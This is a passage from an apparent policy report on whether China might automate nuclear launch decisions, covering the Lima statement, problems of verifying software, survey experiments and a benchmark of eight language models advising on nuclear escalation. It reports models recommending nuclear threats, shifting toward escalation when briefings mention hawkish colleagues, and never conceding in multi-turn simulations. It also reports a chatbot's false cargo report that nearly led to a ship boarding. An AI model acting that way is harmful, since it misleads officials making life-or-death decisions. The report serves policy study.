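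The gap over military decisions has several possible explanations. Xi may have agreed in conversation to something his officials left out of a short summary. Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into a specific military commitment. Or the two sides may have agreed on that commitment and left the announcement for later, as China did with the incident channel. Trump said only that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. He opposed international rules on the same trip, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

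Until China confirms it, Bessent's statement is much weaker evidence of a Chinese commitment than the Lima sentence, which Beijing published itself. The statement is still good evidence of what the American government believes or wants others to believe.

Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen that day, and the three issued a "peace declaration". They reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They set no date for that dialogue and announced no arms control talks. China has consistently rejected three-way negotiations on the grounds that the American and Russian arsenals are far larger than its own. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. The parts of the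 text that Reuters reported do not limit the role of machines in nuclear command.

### Which steps the statements cover

The table below shows how each text applies to the steps between an alarm and a launch. It includes the Seoul blueprint, which China did not endorse, to show how a broader promise would differ.

| Text | China's position | Detect and assess | Decide | Transmit and execute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
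| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Did not endorse | Covered where "critical" | Covered | Covered where "critical" |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | Agreed and published | Free | Covered | Free on the English wording |
| Xi's remarks on AI, September and November 2026 | Published | General principle only | General principle only | General principle only |
| Bessent's account, November 2026 | Not confirmed | Free, unless an assessment counts as a "military decision" | Covered | A human must be "involved" |
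| Three-power declaration, November 2026 | Agreed | Free | Free | Free |

China has made a specific public commitment only on the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it could automate the other four steps without breaking the promise it made in Lima. It has already automated much of the transmission of orders, and a stricter reading of the Chinese sentence would cast doubt on whether that existing equipment complies.

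The Lima statement does not specify when a human must make the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it is unclear how far it restricts even that decision. A leader could choose a response in peacetime, as Lowther and McGiffin proposed for American presidents, and let a machine carry it out after detecting an attack. China could argue that a human had controlled the decision, but most people would probably say that the machine had decided, since it judged whether the attack was real.

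Bessent's wording covers more kinds of weapon but is looser about the human role. A promise of human *control* at least implies that somebody could still refuse, whereas a human who switches on an automatic system during a crisis is "involved" in whatever it later does. Russia could claim that humans are involved in Perimeter in this sense, because its leaders must send a preliminary command before the reserve post can act.

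Specialists have noted that such promises cover little of the command and control chain. In *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a paper for SIPRI, Su and Chernavski (2025) found that no international framework is dedicated to AI and nuclear weapons, and that existing initiatives focus mainly on human control of the decision to use those weapons. They recommend defining exactly how much human control states should require and setting red lines for how much AI, and what kinds, states may put into nuclear systems. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* similarly says that the nuclear risks of decision-support software have received noticeably less attention than autonomous weapons.

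### Why China agreed, and what it cost

China had several reasons not to join a pledge before Lima. It has long argued that the United States and Russia should cut their much larger arsenals before expecting China to join nuclear negotiations. Signing a pledge drafted by the United States and its allies would also have made China look like a late signatory to someone else's rules. Chinese officials suspect that Washington uses AI safety to justify technological barriers, and the United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips throughout this period.

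Talks about AI can also expose a country's weaknesses. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials think the United States should take part in these talks partly because they give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That gives China's government, which publishes almost nothing about its nuclear command system, a reason to say as little as possible in such talks.

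The Lima sentence avoided most of these problems. It did not require China to disclose anything or limit the size of its arsenal. Xi and Biden issued it jointly, so China did not have to sign a Western document. It also let Xi appear responsible while conceding little, at their last meeting during Biden's presidency. This doesn't prove why Xi agreed, but it explains how China could resist the broader pledge and accept the Lima wording without changing its plans.

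For the same reasons, the statement should shift an outsider's estimate only a little. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that China has no plan for automated launch. Suppose also that a government without such a plan would have a 90 per cent chance of making the Lima statement, and a government with a secret plan would have a 60 per cent chance, since nobody could catch it. The statement then multiplies the odds that China has no plan by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. This raises them from 4:1 to 6:1, and the analyst's estimate from 80 per cent to about 86 per cent.

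Suppose China had instead opened its command posts to foreign inspectors. A government with nothing to hide might do that half the time, but one with a secret system might do it only one time in twenty. The odds would increase tenfold, to 40 to 1, and the estimate would reach about 98 per cent. All these figures are invented, but they show why a promise is better evidence when a government that intended to break it would have a lot to lose by making it.

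The Lima statement probably constrains China somewhat. If China were found to have an automated launch system, Xi would be shown to have broken a promise he made personally to an American president. A PLA officer who wanted to propose such a system would also have to argue against the leader's published position, which few officers would want to do. This domestic effect may matter more than the diplomatic one, though it would disappear if Xi changed his mind.

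Other official statements suggest that China will make more military use of AI, at least outside nuclear launch. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle" and had moved from a supporting to a key role on the battlefield. The Chinese and US governments both see AI as central to their military and economic competition. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that this makes it very difficult for them to take aggressive action together, even though both want to avoid a catastrophe.

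Bessent and He Lifeng, who negotiated the 2026 agreements, handle economic policy rather than the missile force. The Chinese officials who speak about AI abroad may not know how the PLA's warning software works.

### The problem of verifying software

Even a broader promise would be hard to check. Arms control agreements have traditionally limited objects that inspectors can count, such as missiles, submarines and bombers, rather than software.

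Suppose China agreed to let foreign inspectors examine its launch software for a step that requires human approval. They would face several problems:

- *Finding all of it.* A second program at a hidden command post could order a launch without the approval step.
- *Matching the code to the machine.* The inspectors would have to confirm that the code they had read was the code the command post actually ran.
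- *Keeping the result current.* Engineers could remove the approval step the day after the inspectors left, perhaps by changing a single setting. The Russian reserve post that Khalin described can reportedly switch between the two modes.
- *Protecting secrets.* Anyone who reads the code may discover how to disable or deceive the system. China would be handing a potential attacker a guide to its nuclear command.

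The last problem is the hardest. As inspectors learn more, they can be more confident that a human is in control, but China becomes more vulnerable to a cyberattack or a disarming strike. This risk is more serious for a country with a small arsenal than for one with thousands of warheads.

Machine-learning software is even harder to inspect. With a rule-based program, an inspector can at least look for the line of code that requires human approval. If a trained model assesses the threat, its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that nobody can read in that way. Inspectors could test the model on sample attacks, but they could not be sure how it would respond to a situation they had not tested.

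Physical barriers, such as China's separate storage of most of its warheads, are easier to check than software. A launch circuit that stays open until a person turns a key, with no electronic way around it, would be simpler to examine than a large program. China has not offered to let anyone examine either. Governments could also exchange written descriptions of their procedures or invite observers to exercises. These steps would not prevent cheating, but a cheating state would have to keep more accounts consistent with each other.

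### What American and Chinese experts would add

Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026 shortly before the Washington summit, is the most detailed joint attempt to go beyond the Lima statement. It sets out an American view of acceptable uses of AI in national security, written by Melanie Sisson of Brookings, and a Chinese view, written by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Both had taken part in the unofficial talks that preceded the Lima statement.

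Sisson is mainly concerned with attacks *on* nuclear command systems. In a Reuters report on AsiaOne, she argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The country under attack might have only minutes to work out whether the rival government had ordered it. If China were prepared to launch on warning, an intrusion that blinded its satellites could look like the first stage of a nuclear strike.

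Jiang proposes explicit red lines that would bar AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons and from attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare systems. The first red line largely restates what the two countries agreed in Lima. The second would be new, and would cover a danger that exists even if neither country automates its launch decision.

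He also wants the two governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. The experts in the unofficial talks had already run into this problem. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that the American and Chinese teams wrote parallel glossaries so that each could understand what the other meant. A shared definition would be most useful if it specified when the human must decide and what information that person must have. It could, for example, require a person to judge the particular attack after seeing the reports from each sensor separately. Neither Sisson's proposals nor Jiang's, as Reuters describes them, include such a requirement for the warning process.

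Jiang's other main proposal is a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. He fears that one country's defensive software could respond automatically to suspicious activity and the other's could treat that response as an attack. A call could establish that the first action was accidental or still under investigation. The incident channel that Trump and Xi approved later that month resembles this idea, but neither government has described it as a line between their armed forces.

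The existing military hotline has a discouraging record. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that junior Chinese officers have no authority to respond, and that nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership settles on a position, which may take days. If she is right, the centralised control that makes China unlikely to delegate a nuclear launch also makes it slow to explain an accident. A hotline might still help with an intrusion that both sides could investigate over a week, but a false missile warning would leave them about half an hour at most.

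## What experiments and one real incident show about machines in nuclear decisions

No outsider has tested the PLA's command software. Researchers have used surveys to test how people react to an automated nuclear threat, but none of the respondents was Chinese. Researchers have also tested what commercial AI models, including four Chinese ones, recommend in a nuclear crisis. In 2026, an American intelligence error showed how software can mislead a military even when humans still make every decision.

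### Why an automated threat might be more believable

A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. The American strategist Thomas Schelling compared such a crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash.

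Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, apply this idea to nuclear launch. To make a threat believable, a leader can put forces on high alert, delegate launch authority to officers, or make the threat in public so that abandoning it would be humiliating. In each case somebody must still choose to fire, and may decide not to. A computer does not take the consequences of a nuclear war into account unless it is programmed to, so a leader's threat should be more believable if a computer controls the launch. Schwartz and Horowitz consider automated launch extremely dangerous, but wanted to know whether it would tempt leaders anyway.

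Three experiments in Britain, with predictions registered in advance, involved 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024, and 117 Members of Parliament in October 2024. All of them read a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to fire missiles at Russian forces there or send strike aircraft against them, but does not mention using nuclear weapons. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning, and rated how far they would support ignoring it.

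Respondents then read that Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. In the human-controlled variant, Putin decides whether to launch. In the automated variant, Russian AI will launch the weapon if early-warning sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. This variant also says that British and American intelligence confirm the system is on. Members of the public saw one variant, and MPs saw both in random order.

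The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the human-controlled one.

| Measure | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | About 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | About 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

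Much of the effect came from mentioning nuclear weapons at all. In the first survey, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35 per cent after the vague warning to 56 per cent after an explicit threat of either kind, and support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Automation made some people more cautious still. When a machine would respond, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11 per cent when Putin would.

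The first survey told respondents that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, which made the contrast unusually stark. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence from the later experiments because a real system might have an override. The public still found the automated threat more credible, but automation no longer had a statistically significant effect on their willingness to defy the threat.

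The MPs' answers are the most relevant to policy and the oddest. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 39 per cent for both kinds of threat, yet fewer of them would defy the automated one. The shift was small, at 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations, which they did not test. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when nobody could bargain with the computer, or may have thought a machine gave them a better excuse to give voters for backing down.

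The accident figures make the result harder to explain. A threat gives its target a reason to comply only if complying is safer than defying. In the first survey, automation raised the perceived risk of a nuclear attack by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line and by about 13 points if it did not. Automation therefore gave respondents no more to gain from complying, but more of them wanted to comply. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of an accident might push a target to back down. That makes sense mainly if backing down would get the machine switched off.

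Explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia compared with the vague warning. The British public saw Russia as more dangerous, and was more willing to increase defence spending significantly and less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons. Automation did not significantly add to these reactions, perhaps because they were already strong. A government that has decided to make an explicit nuclear threat might therefore do itself little extra diplomatic harm by automating it, apart from the greater fear of accidents.

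These experiments provide little evidence about how American or Taiwanese officials would respond to a Chinese threat, and none about whether Xi Jinping would want to make one. The threat they tested, a nuclear strike in reply to conventional weapons, is also one that China's no-first-use pledge rules out. A threat to retaliate against a nuclear attack is easier to believe, so automation can add less to its credibility. An enemy is more likely to doubt whether China's missiles and leaders would survive to retaliate, which the experiments did not test.

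A threat of this kind also works only if the enemy knows the system exists. Schwartz and Horowitz told respondents that intelligence agencies had confirmed it was running. If China automated in secret, the system might ensure retaliation, as Perimeter was meant to, but it could not frighten an enemy beforehand. The findings would matter more if China abandoned no first use and began threatening nuclear strikes to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan.

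### What AI models recommend

Machines can also give advice, and researchers have tested Chinese software directly in this role. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models.

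Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate a crisis. The rest covered arms control, stopping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and whether to build them. The team turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the countries involved and adding sentences. It gave each model every prompt five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

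In the escalation scenarios, the model advised one country and chose among five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. In one scenario, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of the country's nuclear arsenal, which is close to what Chinese military writers fear from the United States. The scenarios had no correct answers. The main score was the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use, with every scenario weighted equally.

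| Model | Developer | Nuclear threat or use, all countries | Nuclear threat or use, advising China | Prompts with five identical answers | Change after adding sentences about survival and a strategic strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | Zhipu AI (China) | 22.9% | 19.6% | 31% | +4.1 points (significant) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek (China) | 20.3% | 18.8% | 25% | +8.3 points (significant) |
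| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba (China) | 15.5% | 13.5% | 37% | +2.2 points |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI (US) | 15.1% | 11.8% | 47% | +4.2 points (significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google (US) | 13.2% | 8.7% | 72% | No change |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic (US) | 9.9% | 9.2% | 47% | +1.1 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta (US) | 9.7% | 10.7% | 36% | −0.5 points |
| ERNIE 4.5 | Baidu (China) | 8.3% | 6.4% | 49% | +1.7 points |

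Nearly all the nuclear answers were threats. Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never chose it. Chinese companies built the two models most likely to choose a nuclear option and also the one least likely to, so a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its advice. Jensen and colleagues avoid averaging the results by country because the models also differ in size, age and safety training.

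The models' advice varied greatly with the country receiving it. Across all models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of the answers for North Korea, 12 per cent for China and just under 10 per cent for the United States. China's rate was the fourth lowest of the nine nuclear-armed states. In a small sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China cited its no-first-use policy. General-purpose models have evidently learned China's public doctrine from their training data. A model that the PLA had trained on its own war plans might answer quite differently.

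Models that showed restraint in a crisis did not always show it on other subjects. Claude rarely recommended nuclear options, but it advised against cooperating on arms control more often than five of the other seven models did. Every model almost always advised countries without nuclear weapons not to build them.

### Hawkish briefings and repeated questions

Jensen and colleagues tested sensitivity to wording by adding two sentences, one warning that the situation threatened the country's survival and another saying that some decision-makers favoured a strategic nuclear strike. DeepSeek's share of nuclear answers rose from about 16 to 24 per cent. GLM and GPT also shifted, by about four points each, while the other five models did not change significantly. When the second sentence mentioned a smaller, tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek changed significantly.

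The added sentences described opinions rather than new enemy actions. An aide who wanted a nuclear threat could make some models more likely to recommend one by describing colleagues' views in the briefing. But a human adviser might also reasonably consider an analyst's warning about national survival, so not all of the change is a fault. The researchers never added the survival warning alone, so it is unclear which sentence had the effect.

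Models also gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and DeepSeek did this for 42 per cent. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, a staff officer who asks once will probably not see that answer. An officer who asks five times has about a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of seeing it at least once, and could show the commander only that answer.

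Some of this inconsistency came from the test itself, because the researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that lets a model's output vary. A military could get the same answer more often with a stricter setting, but this would mainly hide how close the model had been to recommending something else. A consistent model is also not necessarily cautious. Gemini was the most consistent in escalation scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

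The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, and other research is no simple substitute. Jensen and colleagues cite a simulated war between the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which Max Lamparth and colleagues found that AI models could be more aggressive than national security experts. Schwartz and Horowitz, however, cite war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with officers, officials and academics. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that could hack their opponent's nuclear command system launched a nuclear attack. The scenario was too different to compare this result directly with the models' rate of under 2 per cent, but the result is a reason not to assume that human advice is the safe standard.

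Testing a model with a single question may also not show how a crisis develops. In a simulation by Kenneth Payne that Jensen and colleagues describe, models led opposing states over several turns. The norm against nuclear use did not restrain them. Under pressure, they sometimes reduced the violence but never made concessions or withdrew.

For China, the benchmark is useful mainly as a warning about software that advises leaders. All four Chinese models have open weights, so the PLA could download and modify them without the developers' help. There is no public evidence that it uses any of them in nuclear command. The results apply only to the versions tested, some of which date from 2025, and a military would probably add its own data, instructions and tools.

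The prompts were all in English, whereas Chinese officers would presumably write in Chinese. This could matter a great deal, because another study cited by Jensen and colleagues found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. The fixed options were also artificial. When the researchers offered "None of the above" in a small follow-up, models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation answers. In those answers, they usually combined the listed options or attached conditions to one. A test of advice also cannot show whether software would recognise a real missile attack, which is the task China is most likely to automate.

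### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, aircraft took off, and armed personnel got ready to board. Officials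 called off the operation only after looking more closely at the underlying intelligence. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

Schuler attributes the mistake to the chatbot, while The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes it to the analyst. Both can be right, because the chatbot produced the wrong answer and the analyst passed it on.

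A person asked the question, a person circulated the report, and officers prepared the operation. No machine had authority to act, yet a machine's error still put aircraft in the air. The problem went beyond automation bias, because the report looked like any other and officers who received it later may not have known that a machine had contributed to it. Shanahan had warned of almost exactly this. According to CNN, the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for checking information that AI produces.

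The story rests on four anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions. One source said the episode "almost started a war". That is a personal judgement, and boarding a cargo ship would have been a serious provocation but still some way from war. People also make such mistakes without AI. In 1993 the United States suspected another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, but an inspection found none. The difference in 2026 was that AI made it easier for one analyst to turn a weak inference into a convincing report.

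The officials who stopped the operation had two advantages that they might lack in a nuclear crisis. They had time, because a cargo ship is slow and a commander can recall aircraft. A leader considering a launch on warning would have only minutes, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile. The officials could also recheck the original intelligence, which would be harder for a Chinese officer who saw only a merged assessment from many sensors.

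The incident doesn't show how reliable the PLA's checks are, and they might be better or worse. China's centralised command could stop a false report from setting off a local operation before senior leaders had seen the report. But junior officers might hesitate to challenge a report that had already reached those leaders. A Chinese nuclear launch caused by a similar error could still comply with the Lima statement.

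## Reasons China would or would not automate

Because China keeps its command software secret, much of the debate is about what a government in China's position would gain or lose by automating. Reasoning from these incentives can't show what the PLA has built, but it can help distinguish between kinds of automation, since a good reason to speed up warning may not be a reason to let a machine order a launch.

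### A vulnerable arsenal

The best-known argument for automation, from Horowitz and colleagues, starts from what a state would lose by missing an attack. A state that is sure it could retaliate would lose relatively little, so it has no need to risk the accidents that automation might cause. A state that could lose most of its weapons has more to gain from speed and will tolerate more risk. It might automate its warning system, its choice of targets, its delivery vehicles or the launch itself, but not necessarily all of them.

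Horowitz and colleagues thought China partly fitted this description. They wrote that Chinese officials feared missing a surprise attack and that China was investing heavily in AI decision support partly for that reason. Both points rest on Saalman's research, so they do not independently confirm it.

Horowitz and colleagues give reasons to doubt the premise that China's forces are vulnerable. To destroy a missile submarine, an enemy must detect an object, identify it as a missile submarine, locate it and track it until a weapon arrives, which can take hours or days. To disarm China, the enemy would have to do this to every missile submarine at sea at nearly the same time, and also destroy the mobile missiles on land before they moved or fired. A single surviving weapon could destroy a city, so even a small chance of missing one might deter the attack.

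Horowitz and colleagues warn that a government might put its nuclear forces on higher alert or delegate launch authority because it wrongly believed AI had made those forces easy to find. A government with this fear also has other options, such as building more missiles, which outsiders can see China doing.

### Pressure to act quickly

Launching on warning would give China a more specific reason to automate. Kania quotes a 2015 textbook from the PLA's National Defense University that describes rapid response as "a prerequisite for second strikes" and calls for keeping missile units on constant high alert. Faster software would give China's leaders more time to decide whether to launch.

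However, a process with fewer steps gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake. Horowitz and colleagues give the example of Russian missiles that carry no target in peacetime. Automation reportedly lets Russia retarget and launch them all within ten seconds, which presumably made its leaders more willing to remove the targets. But if someone launched one by accident, it would reportedly revert to its wartime target in the United States.

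Automated launch could also make leaders slower to fire. According to former Soviet officers cited by Horowitz and colleagues, the Soviet Union's Perimeter system was meant to influence Soviet leaders more than American ones. A leader who expects retaliation to follow even if he dies has less reason to fire on an ambiguous warning. That would explain why the Soviet Union kept the system secret, since it couldn't frighten an enemy who didn't know about it.

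If he trusted it, Xi Jinping could use such a system in the same way, to give himself time to wait for radar confirmation or even for the first explosions. This would make a hasty decision less likely, but the system might wrongly register the leadership as dead. Xi could get much the same reassurance by authorising officers to retaliate if he died, but Kania thought delegation was unlikely.

### How often would an alarm be real?

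Fast software is only useful if leaders can act on its alarms, and very few alarms may be real even when the sensor is good. Suppose the chance of a real attack in a given period is 1 in 10,000. The sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the periods without one. Over 10 million periods:

1. There is an attack in 1,000 periods, and the sensor detects 990 of them.
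2. There is no attack in the other 9,999,000 periods, and the sensor gives a false alarm in 9,999 of them.
3. The sensor therefore gives 10,989 alarms, of which 990 are real. 990 / 10,989 is about 9 per cent.

About ten of every eleven alarms are false, because periods without an attack are so much more common than attacks.

In a crisis, an attack is more likely even before any alarm sounds. If the chance rises to 1 in 100 and the sensor is no more accurate than before, the same 10 million periods contain 99,000 detected attacks and 9,900 false alarms, so an alarm is real about 91 per cent of the time.

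The right response also depends on which error a leader fears more. Under the rule given earlier, a leader who considers a false alarm nine times as bad as a missed attack should respond only if an alarm is more than 90 per cent likely to be real. A leader who considers a missed attack 19 times as bad as a false alarm should respond if the alarm is more than 5 per cent likely to be real.

| Situation | Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance the alarm is real | Leader who mainly fears false alarms | Leader who mainly fears missed attacks |
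|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 1 in 10,000 | 9% | Waits | Responds |
| Rising tension | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | Waits | Responds |
| Severe crisis | 1 in 100 | 91% | Responds | Responds |
| Severe crisis with ten times as many false alarms | 1 in 100 | 50% | Waits | Responds |

The last row is there because a crisis can also make the sensors less reliable, for instance if an enemy jams them or people misread unusual military activity.

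These figures overstate how often an alarm would be real. If each period were a day, they would imply a nuclear attack about every 27 years, so the real daily chance in peacetime is presumably far lower. If that chance were one in a million, only about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

Engineers who fear missed attacks might make the sensor more sensitive. Suppose it then detected 99.9 per cent of attacks but gave false alarms in 1 per cent of quiet periods. It would catch nine more attacks in every thousand, but in the original peacetime case only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real. Adding a second sensor would help much more. If both sensors had the original error rates and their mistakes were fully independent, an alarm from both would be real about 99 per cent of the time. China's radars could serve as the second sensor, but they detect a missile much later than its satellites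 do.

A person can revise their estimate of the chance of an attack as news comes in, whereas an automated launch system needs someone to set that estimate in advance or a program to calculate it. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer during the 1983 false alarm, later said he had put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, yet he reported a malfunction. A machine configured by a designer who mainly feared missed attacks would have treated the same odds as a reason to respond.

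Better display design could reduce the problem without removing the computer. Petrov's screen showed "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellite had only detected a flash. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that an operator would have been less likely to trust the computer too much if the display had reported only the flash. But the operator would need longer to interpret such a display, and a state that launches on warning has little time.

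### A force that can wait

One argument against haste is that a larger, dispersed force can absorb an attack. If one warhead in twenty survived, China would have 15 left from an arsenal of 300 and 50 from an arsenal of 1,000. Even empty silos help, because an enemy may not know which ones are empty. An attacker that aimed two warheads at each of the roughly 320 new silos would use about 640, more than a third of the warheads the United States has deployed. As China grows more confident that enough weapons would survive, failing to detect an attack becomes less harmful, and its leaders can demand stronger evidence before they respond.

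China's behaviour is a reason to doubt that its planners feel this safe. It has built warning satellites and practised launching several missiles in quick succession, and it would need neither if it were content to retaliate only after an attack had landed.

A state that plans to ride out a nuclear attack before retaliating needs a way to order its surviving missiles to fire. It must keep its leaders alive, let someone else give the order, or build a system like Perimeter, as the Soviet Union did after choosing to ride out an attack. If China relies on a larger force that can wait, it has less reason to let a machine launch on warning, but more reason to consider one that would retaliate after its leaders were dead.

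China's no-first-use pledge gives it more reason to automate a response to nuclear explosions on its soil than a response to a satellite alert. A machine that fired on an alert could break the pledge by mistake, and so could a human who trusted the alert. A system that waited for explosions would be much less likely to do so. China already has a network for detecting such explosions and a way to send orders past destroyed headquarters, which are some of the parts this system would need. There is no public evidence that it has connected them to an automatic launch order.

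### Xi, the Party and the purged generals

Xi has removed much of China's high command. The crackdown first targeted corruption, including in Rocket Force procurement, and has become increasingly political, according to The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026). In August 2026 China removed Generals Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from the Central Military Commission, leaving two of the original seven members active, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The two are Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who also helps run the military's internal discipline body, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

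The Rocket Force has had several purges since 2023, according to The New York Times' *Xi's military purges show unease about China's nuclear forces*. That year Xi replaced both of its top officers with outsiders, which Lyle Morris of the Asia Society told the German broadcaster DW was "more of a political move than an operational move". The new commander, Wang Houbin, came from the navy, and the party later expelled him too, according to the China Maritime Studies Institute's *VADM/GEN Wang Houbin* (2025).

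Horowitz and colleagues argue that a government might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them, especially if it feared a coup or interference by its military elite. This description fits China better now than it did in 2019, though they were not writing about China in particular. An analyst told the American broadcaster VOA that Xi demands "absolute loyalty", above all from those who might have to launch nuclear weapons. In the same report, Yao Cheng, a former Chinese navy officer, argued that Xi had probably lost control of the Rocket Force. Yao fled to the United States in 2016, before these purges, so he probably has no first-hand knowledge of this.

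If China replaced disloyal officers with machines, it would still have to trust the people who buy, program and maintain them. If Xi suspects Rocket Force officers of corruption in buying missiles, he has little reason to trust the launch software they buy. A disloyal programmer might also be harder to detect than a disloyal commander, since a hidden instruction could go unnoticed in the code for years. So far, Xi has publicly responded by appointing new commanders and tightening discipline. No public evidence links the purges to a plan for automation.

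The purges also do not necessarily make an accident more likely. In *Implications of the Rectification of the Strategic Rocket Force Leadership*, the newsletter author chinadrew had serious concerns about command and control but did not think removing senior officers increased the risk of an accidental launch.

Many analysts expect the Party's insistence on control to rule out automated launch, reasoning that a leader who won't let a general decide to launch won't let a computer decide either. Tian Shichen, a former Chinese defence ministry official, told The Straits Times that the Party's complete control has always been the PLA's most important foundation.

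China's insistence on central control doesn't settle whether it would automate. Soviet leaders also insisted on central control, and by Blair's account they built Perimeter because they would not delegate to officers. The disagreement is about whether Xi would see such a machine as carrying out an order he had given in advance or as taking the decision away from him.

Vacancies in China's top military leadership may give Xi a reason to automate. James Char, a Singapore-based specialist on Chinese security, expects the Central Military Commission's empty seats to stay empty until the party congress in late 2027. If Xi died in an attack before then, it would be unclear which surviving leader the missile force should obey. Xi could name someone to take over nuclear authority, but that would come close to naming a political heir, which he has avoided. A dead-hand system would let him avoid naming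 anyone. This motive is plausible, but nobody has shown that it influences him.

Xi's distrust of officers gives him a stronger reason to automate the steps below him. Software that carried his order directly to a launch unit would make him less dependent on generals without reducing his own authority. China's command system can already send orders past intermediate headquarters. A further step would be to let missiles fire without their local crews, as Perimeter does, but only on Xi's order.

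### The PLA's enthusiasm for AI

The PLA wants AI throughout its command system, and nuclear forces may get it as part of that effort. Kania cites a commentary in which the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department called for "intelligentized", or AI-assisted, command decision-making. Liu Guozhi, then head of the commission's science and technology body, expected the highest form of intelligence to combine humans and machines, but some PLA thinkers expected people to move out of the loop eventually. Kania also repeats a report that China would put decision-support software on its nuclear submarines to reduce the burden on their commanders.

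Most of this concerned war in general and may not apply to nuclear units. Kania knew of no nuclear units that had joined the integrated command platform the rest of the PLA uses, and the Rocket Force has dedicated communications for its nuclear missiles. But nuclear and conventional forces were not completely separate, because some of their underlying intelligence and communications systems seemed to depend on one another. An AI tool that the PLA bought to find ships could therefore affect what a nuclear commander believed about an enemy.

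China's modernisation schedule may also favour adopting AI. Hruby and Miller expect states to introduce AI partly according to such schedules, and China is building much of its warning system now.

### Data and chips

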